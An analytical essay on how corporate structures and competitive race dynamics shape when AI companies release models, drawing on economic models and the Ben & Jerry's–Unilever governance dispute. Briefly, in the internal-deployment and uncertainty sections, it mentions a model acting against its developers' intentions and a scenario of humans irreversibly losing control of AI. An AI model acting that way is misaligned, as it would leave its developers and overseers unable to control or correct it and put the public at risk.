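# Corporate governance and the release of AI systems: does it serve society, and at what cost?

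## Release decisions and who inside a company can change them

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each makes its own release decisions, choosing when to offer a new model, to whom and with what safeguards. Two of these companies have adopted unusual corporate structures, partly so that profit alone would not determine those choices. A charity controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Trustees with no financial stake elect most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People still dispute whether such structures have changed any releases, whether the public gained, and what the companies gave up in money, staff and speed.

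Suppose a company has finished a model that would earn money from the first day of sale. The model is good at writing software and finding security holes, so a few customers will use it to break into hospitals that never dealt with the company. The company collects the revenue while the hospitals bear most of the damage. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on outsiders and is not counted in the company's profits. Someone in the company still has to decide whether to sell the model.

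### The parts of the decision

A company chooses when to release a model and how widely to open access to it. It can sell the model today or test it for another month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from fully closed models, which outsiders cannot use at all, to models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has them can run the model on their own computers.) Between those ends, a company can keep the model on its own machines and sell access to everyone, or give access only to selected users in a restricted release.

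Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching accounts for abuse. How well they work depends on how widely the company has opened access. A company that hosts its model can cut off a user. Skilled users who download the weights can strip out the safeguards, as Commey (2026) assumes in an economic model of release in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, and nobody can recall the copies. A good interface can also bring a hosted or downloadable model within reach of malicious people with few computer skills, according to *Beyond Release* (2025).

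The company can also decide not to release the model, but some risk remains. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and much of that use is for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that thieves may steal the model, insiders may misuse it, or it may act against its developers' intentions. Outsiders see little of this internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of it appeared to be absent, although most of the more than 20 legal texts it examined used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use.

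### Two ways to get it wrong

A company can release a model too early or too widely, or hold it back too long. Both errors can come from externalities. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a court opinion about Meta, Laster (2024) gives the textbook account that people do too much of an activity when others bear part of the harm, and too little when others get part of the benefit. Pollution is the usual example of the first and research of the second. Releasing an AI model can both harm and benefit people outside the company.

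The harm from delaying a release is easier to overlook. A hospital that could have used the model to find its own security holes stays exposed for as long as the company waits. The delay may hurt the hospital far more than the lost sale hurts the company, but the hospital's loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Commey's model depends on which groups a restricted release actually delays. A state agency or a criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or switch to a foreign rival's model, options that defenders with few resources usually lack. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders need 1.43, so one year into a restriction about 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, but only half of the defenders. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. The rates alone are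 not enough to justify release, because a public release also equips opportunists who had almost no other way to get such a model. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and each is best under some assumptions.

A structure that slows releases does not necessarily help anyone, but there is a reason to worry more about haste. In Commey's set-up, a private company subtracts from its profit only the share of the harm that it bears itself. Competition adds to the pressure to release early, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not.

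### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the directors appoint the managers, as the law casebook *The Basics* explains. The chief executive runs the business and answers to the board. In a start-up, the most influential shareholders are usually venture capital firms. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), these investors take board seats along with their shares and can hire and fire senior managers through the board. A chief executive who holds back a profitable model therefore has to explain the delay to people who invested to make a return.

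Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Delaware law is the most relevant because Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated there. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* sets out two such duties. Loyalty means putting the company and its stockholders ahead of oneself, and care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess directors who had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly.

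These duties do not extend to the rest of society. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued in a lawsuit that because most of Meta's investors own shares in hundreds of other companies, directors who serve those investors must avoid harming the economy as a whole. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. He wrote that directors serve the stockholders of their own company as investors in that company, and he called Delaware corporate law a "poor vehicle for addressing externalities". Directors may not break the law for profit, however, so regulation still binds them.

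Directors of conventional companies have more discretion than this suggests. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, argues that a board may still choose to avoid harming outsiders, especially if it can present the choice as good for the company in the long term. A conventional company could hold back a dangerous model for six months on that basis, and a stockholder would struggle to win a lawsuit over the delay. Some of what the special structures allow was therefore already lawful, which matters when judging them.

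### What each departure changes

A governance arrangement can change what decision-makers are allowed to do, what they want, what they know, or who can remove them. Most arrangements at AI companies change one or two of these.

**Public benefit corporation (PBC) status** changes what directors may do. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis said Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong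 owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC, by contrast, have grounds to refuse such an offer. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, issued the first ruling on their duties, in *Drakes Landing*. He held that directors selling control of a PBC cannot aim only for the best value for stockholders, as reported in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). PBC status does not affect who elects those directors.

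**Nonprofit control** changes who can remove the decision-makers and widens what they may do, since a charity's directors can put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its charter, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, says the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Investors later bought stakes in a commercial subsidiary, but the charity's board stayed in charge of it, and investors could not vote that board out. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such directors mission guardians, meaning people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the mission.

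**A trust that elects directors** also works mainly by appointing and removing people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake, so the arrangement also affects the motives of the people at the top. The trust influences any one release indirectly, because trustees pick directors and directors supervise the chief executive. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

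Founder shares with extra votes change only who can remove whom. At the time of the 2024 ruling, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but controlled a majority of its votes, because founder shares carry ten votes each. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share that carries no right to profits. Such shares can protect a reckless founder from cautious investors as well as a cautious founder from impatient ones.

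A board safety committee mostly changes what directors know, because its members have a reason to ask for test results before a launch. If it also has a veto, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does, it limits what the chief executive can do. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require such a committee at every AI start-up.

A **safety framework** is a company's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have before further training or release. It makes executives gather evidence they might otherwise skip, and it limits what they may do while the company keeps the rules in place. Management usually still decides whether to proceed. Under the Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide on deployment, then inform the board and the trust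 before going ahead. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

Hardly any of this affects what executives and staff want. Many own shares and grow richer when a launch goes well, and Fried and Reiter identify employees with equity as one source of pressure on guardians to favour profit.

### Why permission is weaker than obligation

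Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors "shall" balance the three interests, but the next paragraph of the statute removes most of the force of that requirement. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. They also satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In *Drakes Landing*, Cook read that last phrase as excluding only corporate waste, which roughly means giving the company's assets away for nothing.

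The hospital in the earlier example also cannot sue to enforce the balance. It may have a claim under ordinary liability law, but only stockholders can sue over balancing, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Listing greatly lowers the threshold for a company worth $1 trillion, where 2% would be $20 billion of stock. But a stockholder who meets the threshold must still show that the directors fell short of the lenient standard, and would gain little money by winning. Thirteen years after Delaware created the PBC, the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* were investors complaining about the terms of a financing, and they lost. Reporting requirements are also weak. A PBC must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

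The legal standard for benefit corporations can protect a board whether it delays a model to the detriment of investors or releases one early to the detriment of the public. *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (Joo, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Michael Dorff, who calls statutes of this type "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". They help directors who already want to act well. Owners can also give up benefit corporation status. Musk's AI company, xAI, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

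Founders can write a binding obligation into a company's charter. Laster points out that a charter may restrict a company's purpose so tightly that a court could declare acts outside it void. OpenAI has gone some way in this direction. On Fried and Reiter's reading, its commercial directors must ignore investors entirely on matters of safety and security. Someone must still be willing to enforce this duty, so the power to appoint and remove directors probably matters more than the wording of their duties.

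### Three tests

The first test of a governance arrangement is whether it changed a decision. Applying this test requires estimating what the same company would have done under different governance, with all else equal. Legal powers are not enough to show that a decision changed because, as Stokel-Walker notes, having the right to intervene differs from using it. A committee that has never blocked a release may be idle, or executives may have stopped bringing it releases that it would block.

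If a decision did change, the next question is whether society was better off. Mission guardians can err in either direction. Critics usually complain that they will do too little, because investors, founders and staff all pressure them. Fried and Reiter accept this and add that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and setting back the mission.

The last test is how much these checks harm a company's fundraising, staffing and execution. Investors may pay less for shares in a company whose guardians can overrule them, although Laster suggests that if investors want social limits, founders could raise money more cheaply by writing them into the charter. Staff may leave when guardians act against management, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023. Execution suffers in smaller ways. Fried told Gioino (2026), in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell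 a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that having to win the agreement of Anthropic's trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Some of that friction is deliberate, since a check that never slowed a release could not prevent a bad one, but it is wasteful when it delays releases that were already safe and useful.

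## Why competing firms release too early: a worked model

A board that wants six more months of testing has to guess what its rivals will do. If a rival releases first and wins the customers, the company has given up revenue and the public may be no safer. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reduced this problem to a game between two companies. A company in the game can release too early because it ignores harm to outsiders, or because of preemption, which means releasing sooner than it otherwise would to get ahead of a rival. Governance that makes directors care about the public addresses the first cause. The game helps show how such governance affects preemption, which is harder to see.

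### The set-up

Both companies start work at time zero, and each picks one release time t. Quality q(t) rises with development time, quickly at first and then slowly. Harm to society h(q) falls as quality rises and reaches zero for a perfect product. Customers value the product at v(q). The first company to release takes a share α of the market, between one half and one, because users find it inconvenient to switch. The follower gets 1 − α. If both release at the same time, each gets half. Everyone discounts the future at a rate r.

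A company that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × its market share

Harm does not appear in that expression. A planner acting for society would subtract it with a weight λ, so each release contributes

e^(−rt) × [v(q(t))/2 − λh(q(t))]

The planner halves the value because two companies split one market, and doesn't mind which of them comes first.

A company without rivals keeps improving its product as long as the product's value grows faster than the discount rate. It releases at the time T when v′(q)q′(t)/v(q) = r. The planner applies the same rule to value minus harm. Waiting both raises value and reduces harm, so the planner waits longer.

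Now add a rival. If both companies plan to release on the same day, each expects half the market. By going a day earlier, either could take the larger share α at almost no cost in quality. The other company can work this out too, so the planned date creeps forward. It stops at the preemption time p, where going first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and then finishing the product properly. A follower has nobody left to beat and waits until T, which gives

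α × e^(−rp) × v(q(p)) = (1 − α) × e^(−rT) × v(q(T))

### The numbers

Qi works an example with q = 1 − e^(−γt), v = q and h = (1 − q)². Here γ = 1 a year, so each year of work closes about 63% of the remaining gap to perfection. The other values are r = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0.6, a milder first-mover advantage than the 0.7 in Qi's own illustration. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the example can show how the forces compare but cannot forecast a release. A payoff of 1 is the value of a perfect product that has the whole market from the first day.

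Let x = e^(−t), the product's remaining gap to perfection. A company without rivals releases when x/(1 − x) = 0.1, so x = 1/11 and T = ln 11, or 2.40 years. Its product is then worth 0.715 after discounting, and a follower with 40% of the market earns 0.286. A leader with 60% earns the same amount if it releases at 0.72 years. Setting the derivative of the planner's objective to zero gives 2.1x² + 0.55x − 0.05 = 0, so x = 1/14 and the planner releases at ln 14, or 2.64 years.

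| Both companies release at | Years | Quality | Welfare per firm, λ = 1 | Welfare per firm, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption time | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.017 | −1.97 |
| Date a company without rivals would choose | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.351 | 0.293 |
| Optimum if λ = 1 | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.353 | 0.317 |
| Optimum if λ = 10 | 3.29 | 0.96 | 0.345 | 0.336 |

Qi splits the loss into two parts. Society loses 0.0015 per firm when release moves from the optimum to 2.40 years because firms ignore harm, and another 0.334 when it moves from 2.40 to 0.72 years because they race to preempt each other. Preemption therefore causes 99.5% of the loss, and still causes 98% when harm is weighted ten times as heavily. Ignoring harm adds little because a selfish company without rivals already wants to finish its product, and in this game finishing the product removes most of the harm.

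In the example's equilibrium, one company releases at 0.72 and the other follows about 20 months later, whereas Qi states that both release at the preemption time. If both did, they would split the market and earn 0.238 each, but either could earn 0.286 by letting its rival go first and waiting until 2.40. The correction roughly halves the damage, since only one half-finished product reaches the public, though preemption still accounts for 99% of what is left. It also undercuts some of Qi's evidence. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within two weeks, as the clustering that the theory predicts, but the correctly solved game predicts a long gap between releases.

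### What governance at one company can do

A duty to weigh the public interest, by itself, addresses the part of the loss worth half a percent. That figure somewhat understates the duty's effect, because Qi's split measures the cost of ignoring harm only after removing the race. If the race continues but both companies count the harm their own products do, as they would under a tax equal to that harm, preemption in the example moves from 0.72 to about 1.05 years. Because products improve fast at that stage, this four-month delay recovers about half of the lost welfare. The first release still comes about a year and a half too soon.

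If only one of the two companies has such governance, the best outcome occurs when its rival can see that it is bound to wait until 2.64. The rival then has nobody to beat, so it holds its own product until 2.40 purely for profit and earns 0.429. The governed company earns 0.285, against 0.286 in the race, because racing had already reduced both companies' earnings to a follower's. The restraint therefore costs its investors almost nothing, and society ends up very close to the optimum. But if the rival doubts the commitment, it still releases at 0.72, and the governed company's wait improves only its own product, by 0.0015.

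A company that cares about harm but is not bound to a release date has less influence than one that is, and how much it has depends on whose harm it counts. If it counts only the damage from its own product, it will not release first before about 1.05, and a rival that knows this can safely wait until just before then. If it counts the damage whoever causes it, the first release comes at 0.72, almost exactly when it did before. The public suffers equally whichever company releases that unfinished product, so the harm gives the governed company no reason to let its rival go first.

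Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proves a more general version of this for a race to build AI that matches humans at every cognitive task. Let D be the damage from a catastrophe that strikes leader and follower alike, and π the chance that the AI is safe. The expected damage (1 − π)D appears in both companies' payoffs and cancels when either one compares leading with following, so a bigger catastrophe does not delay the race. Tan also shows that a company gains an extra reason to go first if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, as a company founded for safety might. This extra incentive equals D times the difference in the two chances of safety. A company that puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 80% would count a tenth of D in favour of going first. Its estimates may be right, but it would reason the same way if it were overconfident.

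Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) lets companies respond to each other and reaches a more hopeful result. In its game, each company advances its technology until it decides to stop, and the danger comes from advancing the frontier. Once the danger outweighs the profit from another step, each company wants to stop if the other does. If companies can immediately see when a rival stops, and trust each other to be rational, one company's decision to stop leads the other to stop. If monitoring is slow or trust is low, both may keep racing until disaster.

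One company's restraint has less effect when it has more competitors. Under Qi's formula for three companies, in which the two followers split the remaining 40% of the market, the first release comes at about 0.28 years. It still comes at 0.28 if one company withdraws and waits, because the other two are still racing each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, which is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed.

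### Standards, waiting periods and promises

Qi also compares rules that could slow the race and finds that a minimum quality standard works best. If no company may release a product below 0.93, the quality reached at 2.64 years, neither can gain by rushing, and both release on the optimal date. A higher standard wastes time. Regulators would also have to define quality precisely enough to test for it. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act, and that a vague standard may only delay release.

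Qi argues that mandatory waiting periods backfire, but the algebra in Qi's own appendix does not support this. The argument is that a company must freeze its product when it submits it for review, so companies would submit earlier by the length of the wait, and the public would get a worse product on the same date. But a wait imposed on both companies multiplies the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same discount factor, which cancels. In the example, they still submit at 0.72 years. A six-month review therefore delivers the same product at 1.22 years, delaying both its benefits and its harms.

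If companies can keep improving their products during the review, a company that expects the rule can file six months sooner and release the same product at 0.72 years, as before. Qi expects the delay to help in this case because the product keeps improving, but only a wait longer than 0.72 years would force a later release. Under this assumption, a waiting period does little good or harm by itself, and its value depends on whether reviewers find flaws and can require repairs.

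Voluntary commitments work in Qi's game if outsiders can observe them and breaking them carries a penalty. Two companies that both wait 2.40 years earn 0.358 each, a quarter more than in the race. Either could still release a day early and earn 0.429, so an announcement alone changes nothing. Qi takes Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause as a sign that commitments break down under competition. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add that companies find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities until release. A governance structure can help here only if rivals know about it and believe that the chief executive cannot get round it, because a board's private conviction gives them no reason to slow down.

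### Where the assumptions may fail

In Qi's game, development always makes a product safer. That assumption fits a company that spends the extra months testing a trained AI model and adding safeguards, but it fits poorly if the company spends them making the model more capable, since a model that programs better is also better at breaking into hospital computer systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that danger rises with capability and that only safety research reduces it. Under these assumptions, delay helps only if the company uses the time for that research. A pause also leaves in place the danger from models already in use.

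Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement. In the scenario, 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. If safety research is productive enough, the company can lower that chance to 8% by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then repeating the full-speed path with a smaller share of its by then larger computing power. This reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%. Nobody knows how productive safety research is. A governance arrangement that gains six months therefore achieves little until someone decides how staff will use the time.

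Qi also gives each company a single release that it can never improve. A company that launches at 0.72 years is stuck with a half-finished product, so releasing early looks very harmful. By contrast, waiting until year five loses only 15% of the best attainable welfare. Real companies update their products every few months, so an early release does less lasting damage if the harm is reversible, though this is less true for models with downloadable weights.

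An extension of Qi's model also lets a company release in stages, starting narrowly, with both its market share and the harm proportional to the breadth of the release. The company learns how dangerous the product is before deciding whether to widen access. Staged release is more useful when the danger is more uncertain, but a strong first-mover advantage shortens the narrow stage because the company gives up customers each week it limits access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models several releases including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, focuses on who gets access first. If defenders get a new model before the public does, attackers stay one generation behind, and the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable either one is. That gap would shrink if, as Commey assumes, sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do.

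Finally, the companies in Qi's model collect the full value of what they sell. In practice, customers keep some of the gain, and outsiders may benefit too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how much of the harm a company without rivals should bear once customers' gains are counted. If customers gain as much as the company earns, the company should pay for half the harm from any catastrophe. If it bore all of the harm but received only half of the benefit, it would wait too long to release. Directors or trustees who weigh every possible harm but overlook the people waiting for the product would also wait too long.

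### How fast to go when the danger is uncertain

Calculating the optimum of 2.64 years requires knowing how harmful the product is. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a technology that could make society far richer or end it. In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of use carries a small chance of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years when the annual risk is 1%, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction overall, but should not use it at all when the annual risk is 2%. Jones made up both risk figures, and experts' uncertainty about the true risk easily spans both, so nobody could confidently derive a release schedule from them.

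In a richer version, adoption carries a one-time extinction risk, and growth rises from 2% to 10% a year if humanity survives. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient γ (unrelated to the γ in Qi's example). The limit is 35% with γ close to 1, 4.9% with γ = 2 and 1.9% with γ = 3, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption and have a lot to lose.

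These limits rise sharply if AI also saves lives. If it halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29% for γ = 2 and 26.5% for γ = 3. The benefit does not fade as people get richer, because longer lives and extinction both affect how many years people live. This is the clearest case in which waiting can be the worse error, because people whom the technology would have saved die during the delay. However, Jones's calculations concern the adoption of AI as a whole, and a company choosing a release date for one model controls only a small part of the benefit and the risk. The calculations also leave out the chance to make AI safer by waiting. Jones accepts that delay may be best for as long as it lowers the risk.

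In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model that kind of learning, with society finding out over time how dangerous a technology is. Choi and colleagues summarise the result as gradual adoption along a convex path, slow at first and faster later. Jones reports that in this model delay can be optimal if the damage is partly irreversible. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a release that a company cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights, than for one that it can switch off.

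Learning can also justify an earlier release. Choi and colleagues model two companies that can either release at once, which reveals whether their technology is safe, or run tests that miss some dangers. Because AI systems resemble one another, each company can learn a lot from the other's release. When tests are good and the advantage of going first is large, the companies race and release too early. When tests are poor, each may prefer to let the other release first, and they can release later than would serve their joint interest. Making companies liable for more of the harm can align their joint interest with society's, but it doesn't remove the advantage of going first or the temptation to let a rival take the risk.

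## Ben and Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk: mission control before AI

A company that holds back a product for the public's sake influences its rivals only if they believe its mission guardians can resist investors. AI companies have had such guardians for just a few years. Outside AI, Fried and Reiter know of one company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that combined investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit. A trust controls Hershey and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, but the trust's and the foundation's missions both depend on the company making money.

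### The agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To secure the deal, Unilever gave up part of an owner's usual control. It could fill only two of the 11 board seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them, so Unilever could not vote them out even though it owned every share.

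The agreement divided power by subject. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of the brand. The mission had 11 listed priorities, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in dairy farming, and the company's articles described it as progressive but "nonpartisan". The independent directors could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance, operations and everything else. A licence to sell ice cream abroad is both an operational matter and a use of the brand, so each side could claim the right to decide on it.

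For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors' own legal complaint, Unilever backed down after they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. The directors may therefore have changed a major business decision to protect people outside the company, although Unilever might have dropped the plan anyway. Quiet successes leave few records, so a history pieced together from lawsuits and news reports probably understates how often the arrangement worked.

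### The break over sales in Israel

Businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales, and in July 2020 the directors told management to plan to end them. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult, because a company that sells in Israel may not refuse customers based on their location.

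On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had that sentence inserted against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it.

Unilever took most of the backlash. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued both Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. Claimants in Israel filed two class actions, the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation, and Unilever shareholders brought a US securities suit that a court later dismissed.

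In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names, for as long as he wished. The independent directors sued Unilever, failed to get an injunction, and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's choice of groups. An arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable, and the directors sued again in November 2024.

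In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which ended the terms of Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If the courts uphold what Magnum did, an owner that could not vote out the independent directors will have been able to remove them by changing the rules on who could serve.

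### How much harm, and to whom

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble," arguing that the guardians harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of their mission as the guardians understood it. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a related arbitration, which is a reason to check both claims with some care.

The largest number in Fried and Reiter's account is a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The news story they cite for the fall appeared three days after the announcement, and its headline linked a 6% drop in the shares to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% drop comes to $9 billion, which is most or all of the loss. The dispute may have contributed, but $10 billion is not an estimate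 of what it cost. A researcher could estimate that cost by comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days between the announcement and the results, but Fried and Reiter do not.

The costs clearly caused by the dispute are much smaller. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a tenth of one percent of the company, and when a fund sells its shares another investor buys them. The promised donations and almond purchases add up to at least $25 million over a decade. Legal fees, lost sales, managers' time and whatever Unilever conceded to Zinger are additional and could be substantial.

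It is equally hard to say why Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, resigned. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged him to end the boycott, but the Reuters report that Fried and Reiter cite links his departure to Peltz's arrival on the board and a failed deal with the drug maker GSK. Unilever spun off a whole division, including a brand with larger sales than Ben & Jerry's, and Fried and Reiter say only that a wish to escape the guardians may have been part of the motive.

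The other half of the verdict is better supported. The directors failed to end sales in the territories. Zinger had held a licence that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew, and he ended up owning the business outright. He would presumably have kept selling there if the directors had done nothing, but they made the sales permanent and lost the leverage that the licence had given them. They did get part of what they wanted if their aim was for Ben & Jerry's itself to have no part in the business. Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

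It is also unclear whether this was a failure of the original mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was outside the 11 priorities and hardly nonpartisan. On that reading, the trouble began when the guardians expanded their own role, which the written list did not prevent because they interpreted it themselves.

Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, judges the same board much more favourably. She compares Ben & Jerry's with Craigslist and OpenAI and finds that the independent directors' formal control was "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission, far more so than contractual promises. She assesses whether the mission survived 25 years under a commercial owner, while Fried and Reiter assess how one campaign affected investors and its own goal. Magnum has emptied the independent seats since she published,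 and that resilience now looks weaker.

One case can show that guardians can backfire, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Fried and Reiter count two failures, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, among companies whose investors could not dismiss the guardians. OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive in 2023. Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its rupture, and OpenAI lasted a little over four after taking in investors. Two ruptures in about 25 company-years would be statistically compatible with a constant risk of anywhere from one a century to one every four or five years. An important difference between the cases is that OpenAI's directors had full control of the business, whereas Ben & Jerry's directors controlled neither the staff nor the money, so Unilever could undo their decision by selling the assets.

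### Where the mission needs the profit

The trust that controls Hershey holds about 80% of the votes and elects every director. Its trustees choose their own successors, as Ben & Jerry's directors did. But their job is to fund a school with money from Hershey, so a trustee who wanted the company to sell less chocolate for the sake of customers' health would be working against the school. Fried and Reiter argue that the trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey is also a conventional Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first.

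The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. The foundation has four objectives: giving the company a stable basis for its commercial and research work, supporting medical research, supporting diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and supporting scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Its control of the board achieves the first objective by deterring takeovers. The other three require steady dividends, which outside investors also want.

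Fried and Reiter cite work by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff showing that the Hershey trust's control has cost other shareholders money, because directors bend to the trustees' preferences. Still, severe conflict with outside investors is unlikely at these companies, which limits what we can learn from them about AI. Their history shows that a self-appointed body can control a large listed company for a long time while outsiders invest in it, but not whether such a body would give up profit to spare the public some harm, because its mission rarely requires it to. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which also have mission-minded controllers, avoid the conflict by having no outside investors.

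### Foundation-owned companies in the statistics

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies like Novo Nordisk to compare them statistically with others. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 of them and about 50,000 other limited companies from 2003 to 2012, excluding financial firms and very small ones.

The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt, with shareholders' capital financing 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at other companies. Their closure rate, which counts mergers as well as bankruptcies, was 1.5%, against 2.8% for the others. Their largest owner's stake also varied less over the decade, by 3.5 percentage points after adjustment for company size, profitability and industry. On an index of long-term behaviour from zero to one, they scored 0.48 and the others 0.46, a small gap given that scores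 typically vary by 0.13.

The comparison group matters a lot because the foundation-owned companies were much larger than the others, averaging 817 employees against 38. In the raw data they lost more managers each year, but they lost fewer once Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for the number of managers. The researchers also compared foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family-owned ones. Most of the differences remained, but the lower closure rate did not hold up against family firms, whose owners are also patient.

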